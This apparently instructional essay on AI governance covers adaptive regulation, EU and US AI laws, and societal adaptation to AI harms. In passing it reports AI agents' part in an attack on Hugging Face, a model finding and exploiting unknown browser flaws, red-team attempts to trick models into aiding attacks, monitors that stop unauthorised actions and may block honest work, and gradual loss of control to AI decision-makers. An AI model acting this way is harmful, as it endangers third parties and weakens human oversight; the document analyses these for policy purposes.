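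That record does count against relying on moral education in place of regulation. Education would have to raise the moral cost of racing above 2 in every company that could compete, including the least scrupulous one, and no known programme comes close. Passing a law usually requires majority support. If education persuades most voters that nobody should sell a copy of a person's voice without consent, their representatives can fine companies that do so, even if the managers disagree.

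## How does adaptive governance work, and who decides?

A law that fines companies for copying voices without consent will probably need changes within a few years, because the software will improve and criminals will look for ways around the rule. Adaptive governance means planning for those changes from the start. Often an agency of experts, rather than a parliament, decides when the law is failing and what to change.

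### The loop

Adaptive governance works as a loop of five steps. For a law on voice cloning, they might be:

1. *Set an aim.* Parliament decides that criminals should steal less money with cloned voices.
2. *Choose an indicator.* The regulator picks something it can measure, such as the losses that banks report each quarter.
3. *Monitor it.* Banks send in their figures, and the regulator checks them against police records.
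4. *Act when a trigger is met.* When losses pass a stated figure, cloning services have to verify each customer's identity as well as the speaker's consent.
5. *Review the rule.* A year later, the regulator checks whether losses fell and whether it chose the right indicator and trigger.

The loop takes time, which matters if the harm is growing. Suppose the banks' figures cover three months, the regulator needs nine more to check them, consult companies and decide, and the companies have another three to comply. The loop then takes 15 months. If losses double every *D* months, they grow by a factor of 2^(*T*/*D*) in the *T* months before the new check starts to work.

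If losses double every 12 months, this factor is about 2.4, so a regulator who wants to keep losses below $10 million a quarter has to set the trigger at about $4.2 million. If losses double every four months, the factor is more than 13 and the trigger has to be about $740,000, which a few unusually large thefts could exceed by chance. When a harm grows quickly, the regulator has to act on weak evidence or find a way to shorten the loop, which is the Collingridge dilemma again.

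### Lessons from cod and lobsters

Much of the theory of adaptive governance comes from research on shared natural resources. In 1968 the ecologist Garrett Hardin argued that people who share a pasture will ruin it unless the government takes control or somebody owns it privately. Dietz, Ostrom and Stern (2003), in *The Struggle to Govern the Commons*, replied that many communities had looked after shared resources by making and enforcing their own rules, some for centuries. They compared governing to an evolutionary race, because technology changes and people find ways to evade rules. They thought a fixed rule was likely to fail because it relies too heavily on what people knew when they made it.

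Canada's northern cod fishery shows how the loop can fail. After a near-collapse, Canada took control of the waters within 200 miles of its coast in 1977. In the 1980s, government scientists relying on data from offshore fishing estimated that the cod were recovering, so the government set generous catch limits and subsidised new boats. Officials ignored inshore fishers, who doubted the estimates because they were catching smaller and smaller fish. The cod then collapsed, and the government had to ban cod fishing. Canada had an aim, an indicator and regular monitoring, but the indicator was wrong and the people who could have corrected it had no influence.

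Maine's fisheries suggest that who makes a rule also affects whether people obey it. Officials there set rules for cod and similar fish using models that fishers did not believe, and compliance was fairly low. Lobster fishers had made many of their own rules, which strongly influenced state law, and compliance was very high. Dietz and colleagues think this saved the lobster fishery from destruction, though they do not credit the rules with the large catches that came later.

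The loop has also worked on a global scale. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to cut production of gases that damage the ozone layer. The treaty lets a two-thirds majority of its members tighten the schedule for gases it already covers, and they did so several times as the science improved. The concentration of the main gases had stopped rising by about 2000.

Dietz and colleagues list five conditions that make a shared resource easier to govern. Advanced AI meets few of them:

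- *Cheap monitoring.* Companies train models inside their own data centres, and testing a model thoroughly is expensive.
- *Moderate change.* Some AI abilities double in months.
- *Frequent contact and trust.* Many researchers know one another, but their employers keep secrets from rivals.
- *Easy exclusion of outsiders.* Few companies can afford to train the largest models, but anyone can copy a model whose developer has published its weights.
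- *Support for enforcement.* More than 1,000 AI employees signed "Pacing the Frontier", but other people in the industry oppose binding rules.

Few other settings meet all five conditions either. Governments can create some of them, for example by requiring companies to register large data centres, which would make monitoring cheaper.

### Tools for changing a rule

A *delegated act* lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, change technical parts of a law without a new law. For example, the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model, one that can perform many different tasks, poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, and the Commission can change this number. Elected politicians keep some control. As amendments in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) show, Parliament or the Council, which represents the member governments,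 can block a delegated act within three months or revoke the Commission's power to adopt such acts. The weakness of delegated acts is that the Commission can change only what legislators listed in advance, so it could not have used one to postpone the AI Act's main duties.

*Codes of practice* explain in detail how a company can meet a general legal duty. Experts and companies can revise them faster than legislators can amend a law, but signing is voluntary. Meta refused to sign the EU's code for general-purpose models in 2025, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that do not sign must still obey the AI Act and show in some other way that they comply.

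A *sunset clause* can become a formality, as Marchant and Gaudet warned, and so can a *review clause*. A sunset clause can also end a useful law if a divided parliament fails to renew it.

### Tools for finding out what is happening

In a *regulatory sandbox*, a company tests a new product for a limited time under a regulator's supervision. Under the AI Act, companies that follow the agreed plan in good faith cannot be fined for breaking the Act during the test, although they remain liable for harm. The Digital Omnibus lets the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models, run its own sandbox. Regulators can use a sandbox to learn how honest companies handle consent for cloned voices, but not to study fraudsters, who will not volunteer.

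*Incident reporting* requires companies to tell a regulator when something goes wrong. But a company can only report what it knows. OpenAI learned of its agents' part in the attack on Hugging Face only after the victim announced it, so a deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident would not have produced an earlier report. The number of reports is also hard to interpret. If the FBI receives more complaints about AI scams next year, there may be more fraud, or more people may know they can report it.

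*Independent auditors* check a company's claims, but the company usually pays them. The French company PIP filled breast implants with industrial silicone while a German firm, TÜV Rheinland, was certifying its quality controls. The inspectors announced their visits, so PIP could hide the silicone before they arrived.

### Regulatory markets

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed creating a market for regulation. The government would set the outcomes it wanted, such as a maximum rate of successful voice fraud, and license private regulators to achieve them. Each AI company would have to hire one. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, which could help regulation adapt faster than it would under a government agency.

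AI companies might choose the most lenient regulator. In Hadfield and Clark's scheme, the government would prevent this by withdrawing the licence of any regulator that failed to achieve the required outcomes. This could work for voice fraud, which happens often enough to measure, but it would work badly for rare disasters. If one regulator's clients have a 1% chance of a disaster each year and another's have a 0.1% chance, the first has about a 90% chance of ten years without one, and the second has a 99% chance. The government would probably see two perfect records and learn little about which regulator was better. It would have to inspect their methods, which would require much of the expertise that the market was supposed to supply.

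### Which way have the rules moved?

Supporters of adaptive rules expect people to revise them in response to evidence. But rules that are easy to change are also easier for companies to weaken.

| Rule | What changed | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| EU duties for high-risk systems | For uses such as hiring and credit scoring, the start moved from August 2026 to December 2027. For AI in products such as lifts and toys, it moved from August 2027 to August 2028. | Looser |
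| EU list of banned practices | From 2 December 2026, a ban on systems that make sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | Tighter |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | The Commission's enforcement powers began on schedule on 2 August 2026 | Tighter in practice |
| New York's RAISE Act | Lower fines, and no ban on releasing dangerous models, before the law took effect | Looser |
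| OpenAI's safeguards against hacking | Stronger monitoring and limited access for GPT-6 Astra | Tighter |

### The European Union

The Digital Omnibus justifies delaying the duties for high-risk systems by noting that the technical standards that tell companies how to comply were late, as were the national authorities meant to enforce the rules. Both delays did happen, and they made compliance harder. They show how ready companies and governments were, but do not suggest that AI systems for hiring or policing had become less risky.

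In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, had also called for a two-year pause. The late standards and the lobbying both pushed towards postponement, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

The Commission's first proposal was closer to the adaptive loop than the final law is. According to Leaseurope, a trade association for leasing companies, the Commission wanted the duties to start after a transition period once standards were ready, with 2 December 2027 as the latest date for uses such as credit scoring. Legislators made that the fixed date instead. Legal 500's law firm note *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the new dates do not depend on the standards, and advises companies not to expect another extension. Fixed dates give companies certainty and remove a possible reason for those that help write the standards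 to work slowly. But the duties can no longer start early if the standards are ready sooner.

The delay also exempts some systems beyond the new start date, because high-risk systems already on the market when the duties start do not have to comply until their makers significantly change the design. A company that first sells a hiring system in November 2027 can therefore keep selling the same system for years without meeting the new requirements. Under the original date, it would have had to comply from the first sale. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

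The ban on "nudification" apps is a clearer case of evidence leading to a stricter rule. The AI Act obliges the Commission to keep the list of banned practices under review, and legislators added the ban because such apps had spread widely since 2024. The ban covers apps designed for this purpose, as well as general image generators that foreseeably produce such pictures and lack reasonable safeguards. Companies that break it face the same maximum fines as for social scoring, and The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that individuals and organisations can also complain to the authorities or go directly to court. This rule was easier to tighten than most because the victims were easy to identify and few respectable companies would defend the product.

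For general-purpose models, the EU had reached the monitoring step by late 2026. The Commission can evaluate these models, restrict their sale and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained these powers. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, adds that the Office has set up a whistleblower tool, which gives it a source of information other than the companies' management.

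The Commission later asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, how these affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter from three research and advocacy groups, who complain that the most demanding duties rest on what companies declare about themselves. The letter urges the EU to ensure that officials can check claims about computing power and test results. This may be difficult with the present staff. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

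### American state laws

California and New York have focused on making companies disclose more. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish their safety policies and report critical incidents within 15 days. Each year, starting in 2027, a state department must recommend whether to change the law's definitions of the models and companies it covers, but the legislature has to pass any change.

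In 2024, before SB 53, the governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, that several AI companies had lobbied against. He then asked a group of experts for a report, and its recommendations on transparency influenced SB 53.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The first version banned releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it closer to California's law. The final version drops the ban and lowers the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. It is stricter than California's law on one point, requiring companies to report incidents within 72 hours. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so these changes could not have been based on experience with it. They came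 from political bargaining, in which the technology industry pressed for weaker rules.

Two other Californian bills from 2025 deal with the private bodies that might check AI companies. SB 813 proposed a market similar to Hadfield and Clark's, except that developers could choose not to take part. The state would approve private organisations to certify AI developers, and certified developers would get some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405 proposed that AI auditors register with the state and that the public be able to report auditors' misconduct. Such reports would help with cases like PIP's if employees or competitors knew what the auditor had missed.

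In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, which his administration considers a burden on companies. Dietz and colleagues would see some value in having several sets of rules. They recommend overlapping layers of government and a mixture of methods, partly because people who are good at evading one kind of rule have more trouble evading several kinds. However, companies then have to comply with every set of rules.

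### OpenAI's "Critical" threshold

OpenAI's *capability thresholds* work like Anthropic's "if-then" commitments. They are part of the Preparedness Framework, a policy OpenAI wrote for itself. Under this policy, a model's hacking ability is "Critical" if the model can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal.

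On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. By 1 September it had decided that Astra had. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains how its staff reached this conclusion. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a public hacking test, but the staff worried that the model might have seen some of the material in training. They built a new test from 20 serious flaws that others had only recently disclosed in V8, the software that runs code from web pages in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did well again, and in the process found and used two flaws that nobody had known about. Experts also had it attack a well-defended browser, and it built an attack that could run commands on a person's computer once the browser opened a file.

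OpenAI responded by delaying parts of Astra's development, adding monitoring that can stop unauthorised actions, and giving only a small group of testers access to its most advanced hacking abilities. It also trained Astra to refuse more requests. When testers tried to trick the models into helping with attacks, Astra refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, two days after classing it as Critical.

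In this case the safeguards became stricter in response to evidence, and OpenAI replaced an indicator that it no longer trusted. This took less than a month, while the EU needed about eight months to change the dates in the AI Act. However, OpenAI itself wrote the threshold, ran the tests and judged the safeguards sufficient. Astra did not refuse 8.5% of attempts, and the public has to trust that another safeguard would have stopped those attacks. The company can also change the policy. The April 2025 version allowed it to relax its requirements if a rival released a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

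### The objection to expert rule

Critics of technocratic governance object that experts make moral and political choices and present them as technical ones. Deciding how strict to make Astra's monitoring involves such a choice. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the monitoring may mistake honest work for misuse and slow or stop it, even when the work has nothing to do with hacking. A stricter setting would stop more attackers but also interrupt more honest users.

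The same problem would arise with a filter that decides who can copy a voice. Suppose 100 fraudsters and 10,000 honest customers apply. A strict filter stops 90 fraudsters but refuses 500 honest customers, some of whom may be losing their voices to illness. A lenient filter stops 60 fraudsters and refuses 50 honest customers. An expert can estimate these numbers but cannot tell from them whether stopping 30 more fraudsters is worth refusing 450 more honest people.

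Choosing an indicator also involves values. A regulator who tracks the total money stolen gives David Hutton's $15,000 almost three times as much weight as the $5,400 that the mother in California lost. Counting victims gives the two cases equal weight, but neither indicator measures how badly each family suffered.

Shannon Vallor and her colleague Ewa Luger made this objection in 2023, when the British government was recruiting technical experts before its AI Safety Summit. In *A shrinking path to safety*, published by the Edinburgh Futures Institute, they ask which technical expert is qualified to judge whether a harm is "significant", or whose values an AI system should follow. Their examples show that narrow expertise can also lead to technical mistakes. Engineers designed seat belts and crash-test dummies around the average man, and women died in crashes at higher rates. Pulse oximeters,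 which measure blood oxygen, were less accurate for people with darker skin and missed dangerously low levels during the pandemic.

Lazar and Nelson (2023), in *AI safety on whose terms?*, argue that the main technical approach to AI safety is inadequate. They call for a "sociotechnical" approach, which means studying an AI system together with the people and institutions around it. For example, engineers could show that a voice-cloning model never produces a distorted sentence without learning whether banks check large transfers.

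Roel Dobbe, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, makes a similar argument in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a response to the International AI Safety Report, which 96 experts wrote for governments. He draws on system safety, a discipline that has dealt with dangerous software for decades. He argues that safety belongs to a whole system, including its operators and the organisations that run it, and that nobody can build it into a model alone. He also objects that the report lists risks without explaining how its contributors chose them or whether the list is complete. If a harm is missing from the list, no regulator will choose an indicator for it, and the loop will never start for that harm. Dobbe acknowledges that the report mentions system safety and competitive pressure, but its recommendations concentrate on technical methods.

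Some people object to broadening the definition of AI safety. In Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, the investor Mike Solana calls it absurd to put threats to human civilisation in the same category as a lack of diversity in AI-generated pictures. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) reasonably proposes judging each effort to prevent harm on its merits rather than by its category. A regulator could still put a possible catastrophe first. The EU's evaluation unit, with 36 people, cannot investigate everything, so it needs priorities it can defend.

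A more practical objection is that regulators depend on companies for information. OpenAI and Anthropic know much more about their models than the AI Office does, and the Commission had to ask them how many incidents they had caused. Canada's officials at least had fishers who could contradict the official figures. When a company uses a model only internally, there may be nobody outside the company who can contradict what it reports.

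Rules set by experts may also lack public consent. Maine's fishers were less willing to follow rules based on models they did not believe, which fits Tyler's findings on legitimacy. A filter that wrongly refuses 500 people may cause less anger if they know who chose its setting and how to appeal.

### Dividing the work between experts and the public

Most critics of expert rule accept that governments need experts. Vallor and Luger write that the British government must acquire technical knowledge of AI to govern it well. Few citizens could have worked out what Astra's performance on 20 browser flaws meant. Dobbe's remedy also depends on specialists, since system safety is a profession. It would widen the range of experts involved but would not by itself give the public a say.

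It is better for the public to help choose the aims and for experts to choose the methods. Dietz and colleagues use the term "analytic deliberation" for structured discussion between scientists, users and the public. In a Mississippi River project they describe, engineers, wildlife officials, landowners and environmental groups helped build a computer model of the river. Most came to trust the model, agreed on how to manage the river and had far fewer conflicts.

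In the best-known exercise of this kind for AI, held in 2023, Anthropic and a nonprofit, the Collective Intelligence Project, asked about 1,000 Americans what rules a chatbot should follow. The organisers chose participants to reflect the population in age, sex, income and region. Participants could propose rules and vote on other people's, and they contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers turned the statements with broad support into a "constitution", a list of principles for training a model.

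About half of the public's principles overlapped in substance with Anthropic's own. The public put more emphasis on objective, impartial answers and on accessibility for people with disabilities. Saffron Huang and her co-authors trained one model on the public's list and another on Anthropic's. The public's model showed less bias on a test covering nine characteristics, such as age and disability, and the two performed about equally well in language and mathematics.

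The participants disagreed about some of the hardest questions. One group wanted the AI to prioritise the needs of marginalised communities, while the other preferred individual liberty and personal responsibility. Neither principle had enough support across both groups to enter the constitution. Keeping only what most people agree on avoids forcing one group's values on another, but someone else then has to settle the disputes.

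It was also a company's experiment with a chatbot, not a way of making law. Anthropic had no obligation to use the result in its products, and nobody asked the participants about thresholds for hacking or about fines. Keeping the public involved afterwards is another problem. In a workshop report, the Stanford Center for Ethics in Society asks what could give people a continuing influence over the rules for AI, as court cases and civil disobedience give them over a country's constitution.

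A regulator could make such an exercise more useful by asking about a decision it has to make. It could give a citizens' panel the figures for the strict and lenient voice filters, let its members question engineers, fraud victims and people who are losing their voices, and ask which filter they would choose. Parliament could require the regulator to follow the panel's choice or publish its reasons for rejecting it, and to ask the panel again when the figures change.

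## What does adapting a society to AI consist of?

Even the stricter of the two voice filters would let through 10 of every 100 fraudsters. Adaptation covers what banks, phone companies and families can do about them. Bernardi and colleagues sort such measures by where each one interrupts the path from an AI capability to the damage it causes.

### From a capability to its damage

The path has five stages. One of their examples is spear phishing, in which a criminal tailors an email to one person to trick them into giving access to a company's systems:

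1. *Development*: a company trains a model that can write convincing emails.
2. *Diffusion*: the model becomes available to many users, including criminals.
3. *Use*: a criminal uses it to write to the staff of an arms manufacturer.
4. *Initial harm*: an employee falls for the email, and the criminal gets into the company's files.
5. *Impact*: the criminal sells the designs to a foreign government, which copies the weapon and kills people with it.

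Mitigation acts on the first two stages. A developer can train the model to refuse suspicious requests, release it gradually, or cut off customers who break its terms. Adaptation takes the model and its spread as given and acts on the last three:

- *Avoidance* makes harmful use rarer. The manufacturer can hide its employees' contact details, which makes the attack harder, or a government can prosecute people who try it, which makes it riskier. Punishment comes after the crime, but it counts as avoidance because its main effect is to deter other criminals.
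- *Defence* makes an attempt less likely to succeed. The company can train its staff, flag suspicious emails, or require a colleague's approval before anyone opens a sensitive file.
- *Remedy* limits the damage from a successful attempt. For example, the company can keep false documents among the real ones, so that whoever buys the stolen files can't rely on them.

The labels depend on what counts as the initial harm. In the California case, a one-day hold on bank transfers is defence if the initial harm is losing the money, but remedy if it is the mother's belief that she had heard her daughter. Bernardi and colleagues accept that people can divide the same case in different ways, and advise choosing the initial harm first and working out the other stages from it. The framework is probably most useful as a checklist, because it can show a company that has only thought about training its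 staff that it has done nothing to make attacks rarer or limit the damage.

### Three threats

The paper applies the framework to three threats. The table gives one of the suggested measures of each kind.

| Threat | Avoidance | Defence | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election manipulation with fake text, video and audio | Make election interference a crime | Run public awareness campaigns | Rerun the election in extreme cases |
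| Attacks on critical infrastructure by terrorists using AI | Detect intruders before they do damage | Use AI to find and fix software flaws | Give hospitals backup power |
| Gradual loss of control to AI decision-makers | Limit automation of high-stakes decisions until the systems prove trustworthy | Require a person to oversee each such decision | Let an agency remove a harmful AI from its role |

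These are illustrations, and Bernardi and colleagues don't claim that the threats are likely or that the measures work. Some of the measures are at least possible in practice. For example, Germany, India, Malawi and Serbia have all rerun elections. Others might have side effects. A campaign that teaches voters to doubt recordings could help a politician dismiss a genuine recording as fake, an effect researchers call the "liar's dividend".

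Unlike the other two threats, loss of control doesn't require anyone to intend harm. Companies, governments and armies might hand over one decision after another to AI because it seems cheaper or better than people. The initial harm comes when AI makes many important decisions that no human can effectively oversee. By then a remedy may be difficult because the people who used to make those decisions may have left or lost the skill, which is a severe form of the Collingridge dilemma.

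One suggested defence is to invest heavily in making AI systems act as people wish. This changes the AI itself, so by the paper's definition it looks more like mitigation than adaptation.

### What each kind of measure changes

An example with invented numbers shows how avoidance, defence and remedy work together. Suppose criminals make 1,000 phishing attempts a year, 5% succeed, and each success costs the victim $100,000. The total loss is 1,000 × 0.05 × $100,000, or $5 million a year. Avoidance changes the number of attempts, defence the success rate, and remedy the loss from each success.

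| Measures | Attempts | Success rate | Loss per success | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 5% | $100,000 | $5 million |
| Avoidance only | 500 | 5% | $100,000 | $2.5 million |
| Defence only | 1,000 | 4% | $100,000 | $4 million |
| Remedy only | 1,000 | 5% | $50,000 | $2.5 million |
| All three | 500 | 4% | $50,000 | $1 million |

Together, three modest improvements remove four-fifths of the cost, because the factors multiply. However, each one saves less when the others are already in place. Separately, they would save $2.5 million, $1 million and $2.5 million. That totals $6 million, which is more than the $5 million the victims were losing.

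Education mainly affects the success rate, because people who have learned to check strange requests fall for fewer of them. It can also reduce the loss if people learn to report a mistake while the bank can still stop the payment. To reduce the number of attempts, moral education would have to reach the criminals, and the studies of ethics teaching provide no evidence on whether it could.

Suppose staff training explains the whole fall in the success rate from 5% to 4%. Without other measures, the training saves $1 million a year. If the other two measures are already in place, it saves only $250,000 a year, by reducing the cost from $1.25 million to $1 million. Training that costs $500,000 a year would therefore be worth the money only in the first case.

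The three factors can also affect one another. At the start, an average attempt earns a criminal $5,000. If the success rate falls to 4% and banks recover half of the stolen money, it earns $2,000. An attack that takes a skilled person a week may not be worth doing for that amount, so defence and remedy would also make attempts rarer. AI weakens this deterrent by making each attempt take less work, just as it could let phone scammers call more people to make up for victims being better informed.

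Some remedies only move the loss to someone else. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a blog post about the framework, suggests insurance or compensation for phishing victims. If an insurer refunds $50,000 of a $100,000 theft, the victim loses half as much, but the criminal still has all the money. This can still be worthwhile, because a small business might survive losing $50,000 but not $100,000. A bank that must refund victims also has a reason to stop more fraudulent payments.

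### The adaptation cycle

The numbers in such a calculation will change as AI improves, so Bernardi and colleagues want society to keep repeating three steps:

1. Identify, forecast and assess the risks that AI creates or worsens.
2. Identify and assess possible responses.
3. Carry out the suitable ones and measure how well they work.

They define resilience as the capacity to do this. The cycle resembles the loop in adaptive governance, but that loop revises a particular rule, while the cycle could lead to a new rule, a new product or a lesson at school.

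The first step needs information from several stages of a model's development and use. Before a company develops a model, its use of computing power may suggest what is coming. Before release, tests can reveal dangerous abilities. After release, usage figures show where people have come to rely on the model, and incident reports show what has gone wrong. Early information gives defenders more time. For example, two American research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, invested in protecting infrastructure from cyberattacks because they expected the spread of AI tools that find software flaws.

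The second step may require inventing something, as engineers invented the airbag in response to car crashes. It also involves estimating each response's cost and how much it would interfere with useful activities.

A society can complete the first two steps and still fail at the third, as happened for decades with smoking. Bernardi and colleagues suggest that such failures may occur because people don't share an understanding of the problem, institutions lack money or skill, or countries don't coordinate. Delay is especially harmful when the damage is hard to undo. For example, if AI puts many people out of work and this leads to unrest, helping them afterwards may be much harder than adapting at the start.

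### Measuring resilience

It would help to know how resilient a country is before something goes wrong. Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, adapt a method from disaster planning, which uses measurable indicators to stand in for things that are hard to measure directly. Their prototype covers cyberattacks and chemical or biological attacks, and has three categories:

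- *Vulnerability* means the background conditions that make harm more likely or worse. Indicators include how many people bank online and how many hospital beds there are per person.
- *Coping capacity* means the ability to respond and recover immediately after a shock. Indicators include medical stockpiles, the number of cybersecurity professionals, and how quickly people install software fixes.
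- *Adaptive capacity* means the policies that reduce risk over the medium and long term. Indicators include AI literacy, security standards for critical infrastructure, and rules that make sellers of synthetic DNA screen orders.

Gandhi and colleagues tried the framework on Australia using public data, but the results were hard to interpret. An international index placed Australia in its top tier for cybersecurity, while only 15% of government bodies met the required security practices in 2024. These figures measure different things, and it is unclear which would better predict how well Australia would cope with an attack by criminals using AI.

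Some of the indicators are crude. To estimate the number of cybersecurity professionals, the researchers used the number of Australian developers on GitHub, a site for sharing code. There are 1.8 million of them, and most probably don't work in security. Another indicator is a B-minus for Australia's plan for chemical and biological incidents, apparently given by Anthropic's AI model, Claude.

The trial identified some plausible gaps, such as the lack of a rule requiring DNA sellers to screen orders. But the researchers did not give Australia an overall score, and they had no definition of adequate resilience or comparable results for other countries. They call their choice of indicators "indicative only" and report no test of whether countries with better results suffer less harm from AI. The trial therefore shows that some of the data exist, but it does not show that the framework measures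 resilience.

Researchers could validate the indicators by comparing many countries' scores with their losses from the same shock. One candidate is the outage of July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted computers around the world. In Australia, it affected banks, airlines and police, and losses were estimated at over 1 billion Australian dollars. AI did not cause the failure, but a large cyberattack could have similar effects.

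Such a test is worth insisting on because an index can record that a government has a plan without showing whether it will use the plan well. Much of the Australian data on biological risk came from the Global Health Security Index, whose 2019 edition rated the United States and Britain as the two best-prepared countries. Both then had more COVID-19 deaths per person than many other rich countries.

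### The Elon University canvassing

Another approach is to ask experts, as Elon University did for a 2026 report on how well people will adjust to AI. Resilience here means how well individuals cope, rather than whether a society can carry out the adaptation cycle.

The university invited more than 4,000 people, including AI developers, academics, officials and campaigners, and encouraged them to pass the invitation on. According to the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Research Methodology, Topline Findings and Acknowledgements*, 386 people responded to at least part of the questionnaire between 26 December 2025 and 12 February 2026. About 330 to 360 answered each multiple-choice question. The main results were:

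- 82% expected AI to play a significantly larger role in daily life and key systems within ten years.
- 56% expected AI to influence, guide or control most or nearly all human activities and decisions by the time they had in mind.
- 53% expected most people to be somewhat or very resilient, while 45% expected them to be a little resilient or not at all.
- 31% expected the majority of people to be more satisfied than dissatisfied with AI's influence, 32% expected the opposite, and 33% expected an equal amount of each.

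These figures are opinions about the future. Nobody tested how people cope with AI, and the questionnaire did not define the difference in behavior between a "somewhat resilient" person and one who was "a little resilient". Respondents also had different dates in mind, because each answered for the period in which they expected AI's role to grow. The Imagining the Digital Future Center itself calls the exercise non-scientific, since the sample was not random. People with strong views about AI may have been more likely to reply, so the results do not show what experts in general think.

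The essays that more than 200 respondents wrote are more useful, because a reader can judge an argument without knowing how typical its author is. The Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Hundreds of global technology experts call for resilience infrastructure and radical change* explains that many respondents called for an "institutions-first" approach. Marc Rotenberg, who directs the Center for AI and Digital Policy, argued that it is unrealistic to expect individuals to find bias and errors in complex systems by themselves, and that they need courts, regulators and ombudspersons. His argument fits the phishing calculation, in which training potential victims changes only part of the total.

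Other respondents disagreed about how much adaptation can achieve. The policy analyst Adam Thierer was confident that people would cope, as they have with earlier technologies. David Krueger, an AI safety researcher, wrote that all other efforts at resilience would be meaningless if humanity went extinct, so reducing that risk should come first.

### Who is paying for it

By late 2026, governments and companies were funding projects under the label of resilience. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) includes societal resilience among its research areas, alongside more technical subjects such as keeping AI systems under control. The institute says its resilience team started with four priorities, including fraud, emotional dependence on AI companions, and overreliance on AI in critical systems such as energy grids. In February 2026, it published a framework for evaluating how criminals could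 misuse AI in fraud and cybercrime (UK AISI, 2026).

The institute also funds outside researchers. UK AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience* announced 20 projects to protect critical infrastructure and other systems that society depends on. Each could receive up to £200,000, for a total of at most £4 million. The programme was closed to new applications in spring 2026, according to the grants website Granted AI.

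International reports have given the subject more attention. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), the latest edition of the report that Dobbe criticised, had more than 100 expert contributors. It calls for stronger critical infrastructure, tools for detecting AI-generated content, and institutions that can respond to new threats, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*. But it does not propose specific policies, according to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*. In July, Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) made societal resilience one of its four main research areas, including work on monitoring how AI is used and responding to incidents.

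The largest sums come from OpenAI and the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which controls the company. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, leads the Foundation's AI Resilience programme. He wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI*, around the start of June 2026, that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants. The Foundation also expects to spend $25 billion on resilience and medical research in the years ahead, but he did not say how much each would get. On 1 October, the Foundation's home page still linked to his post as the programme's latest news.

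The programme has four areas: biological threats, cyberattacks, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people. Work on model safety is mostly mitigation, because it changes how the AI behaves. The biological work is closer to adaptation, since protective equipment and cleaner indoor air would reduce the harm from a new virus whether or not AI helped make it. The total for "resilience" therefore overstates how much money goes to adaptation.

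On 3 September, the day it launched Astra, OpenAI also promised $1 billion to help essential services defend themselves against cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026). The money will subsidise access to Daybreak, a programme that gives approved defenders OpenAI's AI models. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Pledges $1bn to Bring its AI Cybersecurity Tools to Essential Services* (2026) reports that water and electricity suppliers, local governments, nonprofits and banks will benefit, starting in the United States. A week before the announcement, OpenAI and more than 100 other companies had warned of a "narrowing window" to prepare before AI-enabled attacks put public services at severe risk.

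The $1 billion is hard to compare with a cash grant because much of it pays for OpenAI's own products, at prices OpenAI sets. Access to a model is also of little use to a water company with nobody to install the fixes. OpenAI is addressing this in a pilot with an American organisation that shares cyber-threat information among public bodies. The first participants will get training and hands-on help, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

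A water company that relies on Daybreak may be better protected against hackers, but it also depends more on a single AI supplier, which is close to the overreliance that worries UK AISI. If OpenAI ended the subsidy or suspended the model, the company would need another way to find and fix its security flaws.

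## When does adaptation protect better than limiting AI at its source?

OpenAI's limits on access to Astra's hacking abilities are mitigation, and its Daybreak programme is mostly adaptation. Combining the two makes sense if dangerous abilities will eventually spread and defenders can make useful preparations first. People who favour one strategy over the other disagree about how long limits can last, how much they hinder honest users, and which harms a society can endure and learn from.

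### How long limits can last

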